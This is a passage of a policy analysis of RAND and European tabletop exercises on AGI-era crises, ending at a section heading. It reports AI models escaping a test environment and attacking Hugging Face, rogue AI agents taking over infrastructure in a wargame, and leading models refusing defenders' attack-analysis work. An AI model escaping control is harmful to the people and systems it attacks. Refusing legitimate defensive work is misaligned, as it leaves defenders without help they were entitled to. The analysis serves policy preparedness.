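A recent incident gives some support to both sides. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of what researchers mean by loss of control, though the immediate damage was limited. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). Less than three months later,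 NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices for agents that act outside their instructions. The timing suggests that the crisis prompted the policy, but NIST had already held its workshop on AI incidents in May.

Congress did less, and in October 2026 Axios reported, in a story reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), that AI executives still saw no chance of regulation passing. They expected a larger event to change that, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. The companies were working through scenarios for the political revolt that would follow, and they wanted to shape the resulting laws. OpenAI told Axios that it runs preparedness exercises but does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *you yes you need a february 2020 checklist for ai policy*,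 similarly advises people who work on AI policy to have detailed plans ready for when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world.

RAND's argument seems about half right. Small incidents and ordinary administrative work can produce voluntary guidance, but binding law may well not come until something worse happens. If politicians then legislate in a hurry, whoever already has a draft will have a large advantage, and the companies clearly intend to have one. That is a reason for governments to write their own plans first, even if officials doubt that AGI is close.

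### The Robot Insurgency

Turn 1 takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused nationwide disruption, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who did it. The players have to advise the President on whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. Their options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against countries that might be responsible.

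In turn 2, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through machines and control systems worldwide, have begun to take over factories, and are undermining economies and armed forces. Nobody controls them or knows their goals, and they don't communicate. The players reconsider their turn 1 recommendations and choose new actions.

RAND wrote both turns in advance, so a group that spent turn 1 preparing to confront China gets the same turn 2 as a group that telephoned Beijing. The briefer also answers the hardest question for the players by telling them after a week who was responsible, when investigators in a real crisis might still be arguing about it. Because the players had come to an exercise about AGI, they probably thought of a rogue AI sooner than a real committee would when looking at 26 deaths and a map of suspects.

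Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control because of how much harm it could do, though they concede that nobody knows how it might come about. That is reasonable for an exploratory exercise, but the agents' speed and reach are assumptions, and this affects one of the report's bleaker findings. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far in the scenario.

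### Who sat on the committee

Fifty people played, a different group each time. RAND sorted them as follows:

| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
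| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in exercise 4, which had nobody else in it. Exercise 3 had a single current or former staff member and no principal, and nine of its 12 players were junior analysts. It is really an exercise about what young researchers think a cabinet would do. (In their text, Smith and colleagues describe two groups as including principals and the other two as mixtures that contained former principals, which doesn't fit the zero for exercise 3.)

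The officials who attended had relevant experience. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other senior appointees from several administrations. Most of the current officials were civil servants, and some were political appointees or military officers. RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect, people whom other invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This was a sensible way to find informed participants, but they probably took AI risk more seriously than a cabinet picked for other reasons would.

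The exercise may have lacked people with relevant expertise. Smith and colleagues list the departments they invited as Defense (which they call War), State, Treasury and Commerce, plus the intelligence community. They don't list Energy or Homeland Security, which includes CISA, and they don't mention anyone from an AI company, a power utility or a robot manufacturer. The players found that they didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk or how to get companies to switch machines off. This may have been partly because the people who know such things were absent.

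### One attack, incompatible responses

All four groups argued about who had carried out the attack and whether China was involved. The argument mattered because the best response to one suspect ruled out the best response to another.

| If the attacker was | Players thought the United States should | China would be |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move first to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | The enemy |
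| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading | A necessary partner |

A government can't easily rush forces to the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation on network security. This is even harder if the President blames China in the first week and learns the truth in the second, because he then needs help from a country he has just threatened. The scenario could lead groups to make this mistake, but Smith and colleagues don't report how many did, or what any group finally recommended to the President.

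Players in all four exercises wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy. The two are compatible, but probably only if the channel exists before the crisis, because officials in Beijing would find it hard to believe a call from Washington during a military build-up.

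The players also considered it critical to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. Given the attribution problem, they would have been most inclined to act forcefully when they had little idea whom to act against.

Their way out was to look for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options:

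- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

This is perhaps the most useful result of the exercise, because a government can prepare these steps without first deciding whether rogue AI is a realistic danger. The steps also apply whoever is behind the attack, but calling them "no-regret" is a bit generous, because someone still has to weigh the harm they could do. Isolating a data centre cuts off its customers, which may include hospitals, and a rival might read hurried work on US military communications as preparation for war.

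The Hugging Face incident involved the same uncertainty on a much smaller scale. Booth writes that Hugging Face reported the attack to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. It made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. That was quicker than the fictional week, but it depended on OpenAI coming forward. Players in RAND's games about foreign-backed unrest also struggled to attribute an attack in time, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on societal warfare (2026).

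### What the players could not do

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected and to disconnect critical infrastructure before the attack reached it, but they doubted that the government could do this. To stop one manufacturer's delivery robots, for example, officials would need to know where the robots are and whom to call at the company, which may be abroad, since the United States imports many of its robots. They would also need an off switch that still works once an attacker controls the software, so some players wanted physical switches built into the machines. In two exercises, players backcasting about such switches raised concerns about security and civil rights, with good reason, because a switch that lets the government stop every vehicle in a city would be an attractive target for the next attacker.

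Players also asked for a list of what to disconnect first. Lacking anything better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors. Officials can learn from a list of sectors that water is important, but not which pumping station to disconnect or how that would affect the people downstream. The players saw this problem too, and asked for estimates of the social and economic damage their own emergency measures would cause.

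The next gap was in rapid analysis of AI models. Players wanted the government to be able to capture a copy of the hostile agent and study it to learn who had made it, whether the attack was deliberate or accidental, and how to stop it. They weren't sure who should do this work. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work at private companies, and suggested some form of rapid partnership with AI laboratories. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the agent was doing.

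The July 2026 incident raised a problem that the players' requests didn't cover. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Leading American models had refused to process the data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, as Geo News reported in *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). A partnership between government and laboratories would have to decide in advance who gets access to models that don't refuse such work, and how fast.

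In turn 2, every group wanted to attack the rogue agent, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area and would presumably damage much of the responders' own equipment. Players also wanted to understand the agent's goals, in the hope of communicating with it. Every group asked for backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. At least some players in every group also wanted a plan for continuing to develop AI during the attack, since they expected to need it for defence, but nobody seems to have worked out how to do this while isolating data centres.

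One group noticed that by turn 2 the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Calls to companies, allies and Beijing might not get through, or might not be trustworthy if they did, which threatens nearly everything else on the list. That group asked for secure communications that would be ready to use at once. Players in the other three groups also recommended large-scale coordination in turn 2, apparently without asking which communications systems they would use.

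Players in two exercises discussed the public. In turn 1 they mainly wanted to prevent panic. In turn 2 they disagreed about what citizens should do. Some thought a threat on this scale might call for a kind of civil defence, in which people destroyed dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery, and might make the damage worse. They agreed only that the government would need some kind of message.

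Above all, the players said the country had no plan. They wanted one that would let officials identify, track and shut down compromised systems, including robots. They also asked for plans for public messaging, rapid diplomacy and rules of engagement against an opponent that exists mainly in cyberspace. According to Smith and colleagues, participants indicated that the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for such a response.

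This agrees with what Peter Huang said after the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation in April 2025. It comes from a group that included several former senior officials, which makes it better evidence than a single remark, but it also can't rule out classified plans. Smith and colleagues don't say how many of the 17 officials shared this view, and former officials' knowledge may be out of date. The safest reading is that no plan was familiar enough for anyone in these exercises to bring up, and in a crisis that moves this quickly, an unfamiliar plan might not be much better than none.

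### How notes became findings

A notetaker at each exercise recorded the issues players discussed, the capabilities and playbooks they asked for, and needs that the conversation only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the exercises then identified "key issues" in the notes, the judgements they thought the players' decisions had depended on. The analysts listed capabilities and playbooks based on these issues, and compared the four runs.

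The report lists seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks, but these contain far fewer than 19 separate findings because the same concern can appear in all three groups. For example, if a player asks which water plants to disconnect, that question can support a key issue about what to unplug, then a capability for selective shutdown, and then a playbook for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure.

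Each step relies on the analysts' judgement, which outsiders can't check. Smith and colleagues don't describe a fixed rule for what counted as a key issue, or say whether two analysts sorted the same notes independently. They helpfully note when an issue came up in all four exercises, or in only one or two, but they don't say which one or two, so readers can't tell whether the officials in exercise 4 had the same worries as the junior analysts in exercise 3. That comparison would have been useful, and was possible because the groups were uneven.

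RAND later made part of this process more systematic. According to its *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts (2026), notetakers in 26 games about economic disruption and its effects on business and society filled in a standard template, an internal AI tool combined the notes, and staff checked the result. A template makes it less likely that one notetaker skips what another writes down, but the notes are still a record of what people said they would want.

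RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, to sharpen the discussion. Designers often do this, as Molander and colleagues did in 1995, but it makes agreement between the groups weaker evidence than it looks. If the designers rewrote the briefing to bring players to the interesting disagreements faster, later groups may have got there because of the rewriting. Smith and colleagues don't list the changes, so nobody outside RAND can judge how much they mattered.

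The format also settled some questions in advance. The National Security Advisor has already called the meeting when turn 1 begins, so the players never have to decide whether an odd pattern of robot failures deserves the cabinet's attention. The exercise therefore can't examine the lack of an emergency threshold, which worried Somani and colleagues. In 1995, the players' first recommendation was to put one office in charge of the federal response to cyberattacks. None of the seven key issues in 2025 is about who leads, perhaps only because the facilitator was already chairing the meeting.

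The exercise also didn't test an existing response plan. RAND didn't score the groups' recommendations or estimate how many people each would have saved, and it would have had little basis for doing so. The exercise is therefore evidence that players repeatedly wanted selective shutdown, but not that selective shutdown would have worked or that it should be funded ahead of backup systems. Smith and colleagues present the report as an initial view.

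They also suggest that RAND could run a better test in future by giving players a working system for rapid attribution, or infrastructure that the government had already strengthened, and seeing whether it helps. RAND could also give players finished playbooks to criticise. If players who knew on the first day that no state was behind the attack still spent turn 1 arguing about China, rapid attribution would be less useful than all four groups supposed. RAND's 2026 synthesis on loss of control, another *Infinite Potential* report, draws on 26 games in five scenarios, which do not include Robot Insurgency.

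## RAND's later exercises on pandemics, cyberattack and unrest

Robot Insurgency accounted for four of the 52 exercises that Girven had counted by October 2025. Each exercise takes two hours, so the 1,400 player-hours in that count equal about 700 seats, or 13 to 14 players per session. RAND now says there have been hundreds of sessions.

Exercise designers can test whether the answers depend on the participants by repeating a scenario with several groups, and whether a need is specific to one scenario by running several. Smith and colleagues planned early on to combine the results, reasoning that a capability useful in several crises is worth developing. Funding such capabilities is an attractive way for a government to spend a limited budget, but the reasoning holds only if the sessions are reasonably independent of each other.

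### Viral Uplift

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises about an AI-designed virus. The exercises involved 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts, more than twice as many people as Robot Insurgency.

The scenario starts when a virus generated with AI accidentally escapes and causes a global pandemic. Several states and non-state groups then race to acquire similar weapons. The players have to deal with the outbreak and the race at the same time. Health agencies would handle the outbreak, while diplomats and intelligence agencies would handle the race, and both groups would want the same few scientists.

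According to Shenk and colleagues, the players' advice depended on several judgments, including whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI mostly speeds up existing weapons programmes, the government can more closely watch the countries and groups it already worries about. But a list of known suspects is much less useful if AI lets people do what they couldn't have done before. The players needed a technical answer to this question, and in a real crisis they would probably get several conflicting ones.

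The players also debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. A government can press a company to tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Pursuing dangerous groups avoids that problem, but the government has to find them first. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a brief summary on ThinkTankWeekly, a site that tracks think-tank research, reports that the players thought containing advanced AI was probably infeasible. They saw a need for both approaches and put more weight on resilience, for example through vaccines and drugs.

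Another issue was where to set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence, meaning how far a state could go towards such a weapon before the United States threatened it or used force. Deterrence is difficult in this scenario because the pandemic began by accident. Threatening to punish whoever releases a virus doesn't stop a careless laboratory from leaking one, and it gives the laboratory a reason to hide the leak. The threat might still deter the states that join the race later.

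Players also felt a tension between security and scientific and commercial progress. Rules that slow down a weapon maker can also slow down vaccine researchers, whom the government would need most during a pandemic. An official who wanted to restrict biological AI tools on the day of the outbreak would need a list, drawn up beforehand, of who keeps access.

Players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top capability. This means spotting an unusual disease quickly, for instance from hospital reports or routine sewage testing. They also wanted to monitor the spread of AI-enabled biological weapons and asked for more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

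Surveillance has the same advantage as the "no-regret" steps in Robot Insurgency, since an early warning is useful no matter who made the virus or whether they meant to release it. But it does little about the race for weapons. If players still ranked it first, they may have thought the government was more likely to catch an outbreak early than to stop every group that wanted to cause one.

It is hard to tell how much AI influenced this choice. After Covid-19, almost any group given a fictional pandemic would ask for an earlier warning. RAND could check by telling half the groups that the virus was natural and keeping everything else the same. If both halves put surveillance first, the finding would apply to pandemics in general. The government might then have an even better reason to fund surveillance, because natural outbreaks will keep happening, but the finding would be less relevant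 to preparing for AI.

The ranking also doesn't measure how well the current system works. Players can say they want faster warning without knowing how fast it is now. Health officials could measure that speed in a functional exercise by giving laboratories and hospitals mock results and timing how long the warning takes to reach Washington.

### How strong is the other side's AI?

Two Moonshots, the first scenario on which RAND published a report, involves no attack. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In turn 1, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the US government for direct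 support.

The players had to decide how much to believe each claim. China's timetable assumed technical progress that might not happen, and the company had an obvious interest in interpreting its own results favourably. Players wanted the government to have the ability to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and a framework for dealing with the companies that build it. Many also favoured helping American firms with capital investment and looser energy regulations. They looked for ways to give AI laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

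The players' advice depended on what they thought AGI would bring. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a real advantage favoured more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed America up. Those who emphasised safety were willing to trade some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. How much time was left to act also depended on what each player meant by AGI. Better intelligence would therefore settle only part of the argument, since a committee could agree on every fact in the briefing and still disagree about what to do.

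Cyber Surprise puts a similar committee under more pressure. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* (2026), published in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the exercise in detail. RAND ran it six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. At the start of the scenario, US intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO that automates software engineering, including fixing security weaknesses. The United States has long used such weaknesses to get into Chinese networks and is now losing that access.

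Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens its semiconductor production. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it. The attacker could also be an AI system that its operators no longer control, or somebody else taking advantage of the confusion.

Many players wanted to respond aggressively. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several saw this as a "use-it-or-lose-it" situation. They feared that the balance of power was shifting permanently, which they thought could justify risking retaliation.

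That would be alarming in real officials, but the format makes escalation easy, because no Chinese team retaliates against a group that sabotages LING MAO. The players also face a deadline, because their access shrinks while they talk. But a real committee would face the same deadline, and some players in Two Moonshots reasoned in much the same way without an attack to provoke them. It seems fairly solid that people accept more risk when they expect a rival's advantage to last, but it is much less clear how often a real president would take their advice.

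The players in Cyber Surprise also had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do, and they didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed. Their ignorance of American models is more surprising and ought to be easier to fix, since officials could ask the companies or test the models themselves. Players repeatedly asked for playbooks on protecting critical infrastructure, managing economic disruption and coordinating with allies.

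### Unrest at home

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) describes seven games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, with China again as the adversary. A Chinese information campaign exploits Americans' grievances about losing jobs to AI and their worries about its safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players acting as cabinet members included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers.

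They thought that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough against such a fast campaign. Part of the difficulty was working out what was happening. A crowd outside a data centre might contain ordinary protesters, people drawn there by foreign propaganda and a few saboteurs. The government has to protect the protesters' rights while looking for the saboteurs, and it may not know for weeks which posts came from abroad.

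State and local officials could be the first to face all this, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the AI systems involved. RAND recommends naming a lead for campaigns that cross jurisdictions. The key issues in Robot Insurgency did not include who should lead, so the change of scenario did raise a new issue. RAND also recommends joint attribution with allies, and forming partnerships with AI developers and online platforms before a crisis.

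RAND's description of the players mentions no state or local officials. If none took part, people with federal or academic backgrounds had to guess what a governor's office would know and whom it would call.

Another of RAND's conclusions goes beyond what a game can show. Players concluded that hostile narratives succeed because their audience already distrusts the government and AI firms, not because the narratives are convincing. This may well be true, but the exercise had no real public on which to test it. The designers wrote a campaign that succeeded, and the players suggested why. RAND also recommends retraining workers, teaching people about AI and getting credible safety commitments from AI companies. There may be good arguments for all of these, but it would take surveys and experiments to find out whether they would make foreign propaganda less effective.

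### Pooling the games

RAND has also started to combine games from different scenarios. Its synthesis on loss of control covers 26 games that it ran between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios: one about energy in Europe, one about energy on the Korean peninsula, Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. Several of these seem, from their titles, only loosely about machines that escape human control. RAND describes the subject more broadly, as getting through a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse.

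This mixture is useful for finding needs that many crises share. It is less useful for planning against loss of control, because a request that came up in most of the energy games might be irrelevant to a runaway AI system. A planner would want to know which scenarios produced each recommendation.

RAND ran another set of 26 games, on economic disruption, from April 2025 to May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could respond. They also repeatedly warned that a few AI companies could grow powerful enough to resist oversight. RAND recommends emergency spending tools that the government authorises in advance and can activate when job losses cross a threshold. This recommendation resembles the triggers that Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024, and it is more specific than most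 of what the security scenarios produced.

Counting how many of these reports mention a need would exaggerate the evidence for it, because some games probably count twice. Business and Civil Society is in both sets of 26 games, and the dates of the two sets overlap. Cyber Surprise has its own report and is also part of the synthesis on loss of control. RAND has also published a synthesis of 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios, from October 2025 to February 2026, which may include some of the same sessions.

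With Robot Insurgency included for comparison, the individual scenarios and the economic games produced these gaps:

| Scenario | Runs | Who played | Gaps that other scenarios share | Gaps found mainly here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Experienced policymakers, among others | Checking claims about AI; a framework for dealing with AI companies | Judging whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead |
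| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts | Better intelligence | Biological surveillance and early warning; monitoring the spread of biological weapons |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | RAND analysts, outside experts, some former senior officials | Attribution; knowledge of Chinese and American AI; coordination with allies; plans for protecting infrastructure | None that stands out |
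| Societal Warfare | 7 | Former federal officials, law students, academics, RAND researchers | Attribution; knowledge of AI development; partnerships with AI companies; coordination with allies | Links between federal and state officials; responses to influence campaigns |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | Former officials, business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts, researchers | Independent evaluation of AI systems; playbooks for dealing with AI companies | Emergency spending tools; a tax system that can cope with less income from wages |
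| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 17 current or former officials, 33 analysts | Attribution; rapid analysis of AI models; arrangements with companies; international coordination | Selective shutdown of machines; ways to attack a rogue AI |

The most common gap is the government's limited knowledge of what AI systems can do. It appears in every row except Viral Uplift, where the players still needed similar knowledge to decide whether AI was a force multiplier or a game changer. Arrangements with AI companies come up nearly as often, and attribution comes up in three scenarios.

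### Does agreement between sessions prove a gap?

Dozens of groups may have asked for the same things because they shared a format or had some people in common, so their agreement does not by itself show that the government lacks those things.

RAND's method guarantees some of the agreement, because the notetakers listen for playbooks that players want. They would list missing playbooks even in a country that had excellent ones, if the players hadn't read them. The number of sessions in which players wanted a playbook is therefore almost no evidence about whether one exists. What the players wanted in the playbook, or which capability they would fund first, is more informative.

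The scripts explain some of the agreement on attribution. In Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise, the designers withheld the attacker's identity, so every group would have struggled to identify the culprit, however good America's investigators are. The players did show how much depends on identifying the attacker, which is a good reason to value fast attribution. Finding out how slow attribution is now would require studying real investigations.

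Some of the same people also took part in several exercises. Gregory Smith helped write the reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and Societal Warfare, while Matt Chessen, Rich Girven and Joel Predd each worked on two of those four. RAND's own staff played in at least three of the scenarios in the table. RAND recruited partly through personal recommendations, and people who know each other and read the same policy papers are likely to have the same wishes. Far fewer than 700 different people may have filled those 700 seats.

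Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how much information related observations contain. If *n* is the number of sessions and ρ is the correlation between their results, the sessions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A ρ of 0 means that the sessions have nothing in common, and a ρ of 1 means that they are copies of each other. The right figure for RAND's games is anybody's guess. If it were 0.1, the 52 sessions would be worth eight or nine independent ones, and if it were 0.3, they would be worth about three. At 0.3, even 500 sessions would still be worth only about three. Past a certain point, RAND would learn more from having another organisation run a single scenario its own way than from running a hundred more sessions itself.

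Still, the format can't explain all the findings. The economic games were about jobs, taxes and corporate power, yet they led to a recommendation that the government evaluate frontier AI systems itself instead of relying on what the laboratories report. That is more telling than players asking for disease surveillance in a pandemic or off switches for hostile robots, since those requests follow almost directly from the plot.

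Disagreement among the players also strengthens this finding. In Two Moonshots, some wanted to race China and others wanted to reach an understanding with it, but both camps would need to know whether the claims about AGI were true. Funding doesn't seem to explain the result. Philanthropies that support work on AI risk, including Good Ventures and Longview, helped pay for Robot Insurgency and the synthesis on loss of control, though RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. RAND paid for the Societal Warfare and economic games from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts, and players in those games also wanted better knowledge of AI.

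This gap therefore has the best support of those that recur. It is also easy to check without a game, since an auditor could ask which agency would test a newly announced model, how many days it would need, and whether the developer would have to hand the model over.

Exercises with different players can help with the other gaps. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions in which senior officials played cabinet members, but these used the same "Day After" method, so they can't show what the format contributes. RAND's video *Inverted Rook* (2026) presents a better comparison, a wargame about attacks on critical infrastructure that brings together national security leaders, emergency managers and private infrastructure operators. In one scenario, China moves to invade Taiwan while hackers target American banks and the power grid comes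 under attack.

RAND has led these games with federal officials and state and local partners. The games showed a need for playbooks that connect local action to national plans, and for clearer authority for the federal government to act early, before anyone knows whether the disruptions are deliberate or who is responsible. This makes the similar finding from Societal Warfare more believable, because this time the players included the people who would have to do the work. RAND also ran these games, though, so they aren't a fully independent check. The scenario doesn't require advanced AI, which suggests that the United States would have to fix the links between Washington and the states even if AGI never arrived.

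## Exercises with senior officials in Europe and Canada

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models) and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran three tabletop exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each exercise put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet ministers, for a total of 45 to 60, about three times as many as in Robot Insurgency. These officials might have to deal with a crisis themselves, whereas RAND's American games relied heavily on analysts and former officials. RAND published the findings on 1 July 2026.

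The exercises used the two-turn "Day After" format. The designers relied for the science on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

### FlowGPT and its open rival

In turn 1, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The ministers know which company to call, and because it depends on their support, they could press it to tighten its safeguards, suspend accounts or hand over what it knows about the attackers. But acting against the company means admitting that the government failed to oversee something it had paid for, and damaging a firm that the state treats as a strategic asset.

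In turn 2, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety restrictions. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The ministers lose their leverage because the criminals can switch to this model. There is no account to suspend when criminals run a copy on their own computers, and threatening to withdraw funding has no effect on a company that never received any. Restricting FlowGPT might now backfire if defenders lose a useful tool while attackers keep an equivalent one.

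The two turns separate a government that is reluctant to act from one that can't. They also push the players towards certain answers. The second turn is fixed, as in Robot Insurgency, so a group that restricted FlowGPT early can't find out whether this gained any time. And people who have just lost their leverage will probably ask for measures that don't need any, such as stronger cyber defences. That request is therefore weaker evidence than the players' difficulties in turn 1, when they still had options.

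RAND's summary covers the issues that dominated all three sessions but unfortunately gives no differences between the countries, though some seem likely. The French government has openly championed a domestic developer, Mistral, so the embarrassment over FlowGPT may have felt more familiar to the French officials than to the Dutch. If the Dutch officials were just as reluctant to act against the company, the problem would look more general.

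### When does it become a crisis?

The officials debated when AI-enabled cyberattacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis. They had no agreed trigger for escalation, and according to RAND they spent time discussing what they were facing instead of responding to it. They wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds in advance.

Somani and colleagues worried about this gap, which would be harmful in the FlowGPT scenario. Until somebody decides that the emergency plan applies, the cyber agency treats each break-in as an ordinary case, the ministry that funded FlowGPT has good reason to accept this, and the criminals go on to attack another hospital.

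The players argued about this even though the cabinet was already in session, so a trigger that only summons ministers would not have helped much. It would also have to activate something, such as a legal power, a budget or a decision made earlier.

Some of the debate may have been useful, because Robot Insurgency showed how badly a government could go wrong by deciding too quickly what it was facing. RAND's summary omits how long the European officials argued and what they would otherwise have done with the time. The organisers could find out by giving half of the groups a written threshold and comparing how soon each group makes its first decision.

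### What a usable trigger has to specify

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, then applied them on paper to ten cases. They classed five cases as "escalate", two as "alert" (share information or offer help) and three as "discard". The test was small and run by the people who wrote the criteria, and they say that tabletop exercises with a wider range of participants would strengthen it. It is mainly useful for showing how existing rules can miss an emergency.

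Many rules on AI incidents apply only once harm has occurred. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, the theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act, which applies in all three countries that played FlowGPT, also mostly requires harm to have happened. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose treating three kinds of AI incident similarly: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its system.

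Rules can also miss harm that is spread across many small incidents. SB 53 refers to "a single incident", so a thousand minor break-ins might never count as a major one. EU financial regulation requires banks to group computer failures that have the same root cause and assess them together.

The rules also differ in where they set the threshold. SB 53 sets it at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, which is clear but leaves out a lot. The AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" without saying how a developer would measure that. The financial rules fall in between. Their thresholds are based on the customers affected (over 100,000, or a tenth of all users), the hours of disruption (over 24), the member states involved (at least two) and the cost (over €100,000).

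Another difficulty is that cyberattacks never stop. A trigger that fires whenever criminals use AI would be on all the time, and officials would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues discuss this problem mainly in connection with chatbots that harm users' mental health, where the damage is continuous and has no obvious start. They borrow a solution from banks, which expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. This approach seems to suit FlowGPT even better, since the officials were asking how far above normal the attacks had to be. But it requires knowing the normal level, and most of the data on AI misuse belongs to the developers.

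The first question in their framework, whether AI helped cause the incident, would work badly in a FlowGPT crisis. They discarded the case of an alleged ricin poisoning plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The framework allows for degrees of confidence, and the question makes sense for deciding which cases belong to AI specialists. But a minister may see hospitals failing weeks before investigators can tell which model helped write the malicious software. A national trigger should probably depend on the damage, and investigators can examine AI's role after the response begins.

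A trigger for a crisis like FlowGPT would have to specify at least the points below. The examples are invented, and the numbers only show how precise the trigger would need to be.

| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| What officials count | Confirmed break-ins at hospitals, utilities, banks and public offices |
| The level | Three times the normal weekly number, or two essential services down for more than 24 hours |
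| Which incidents count together | Those within 30 days that share a method or tool |
| What counts before any harm | Theft of FlowGPT's weights, or the open release of an equally capable model |
| How sure officials must be | Reasonable suspicion to start the response; stronger evidence of AI involvement before restricting a model |
| Who decides | The cyber agency reports; a named minister declares a crisis within six hours or explains in writing why not |
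| What follows | Demands for the developer's data, calls to allies, temporary limits on access to the model |
| How it ends | Two weeks below the threshold, unless parliament extends it |

The minister has a deadline because an official who can wait often will. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British international affairs think tank Chatham House, goes further and calls for emergency powers that activate automatically under conditions set in advance. These powers would let governments demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions on AI systems, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency.

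A bad statistic could trigger automatic powers, and an attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay just below it. A reasonable compromise is to automate the low-risk steps, such as warning allies and requesting data, and leave it to a person to decide whether to cut off a model that thousands of businesses use. A false alarm would then waste little more than an afternoon of the government's time.

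### Judging a company the state has paid for

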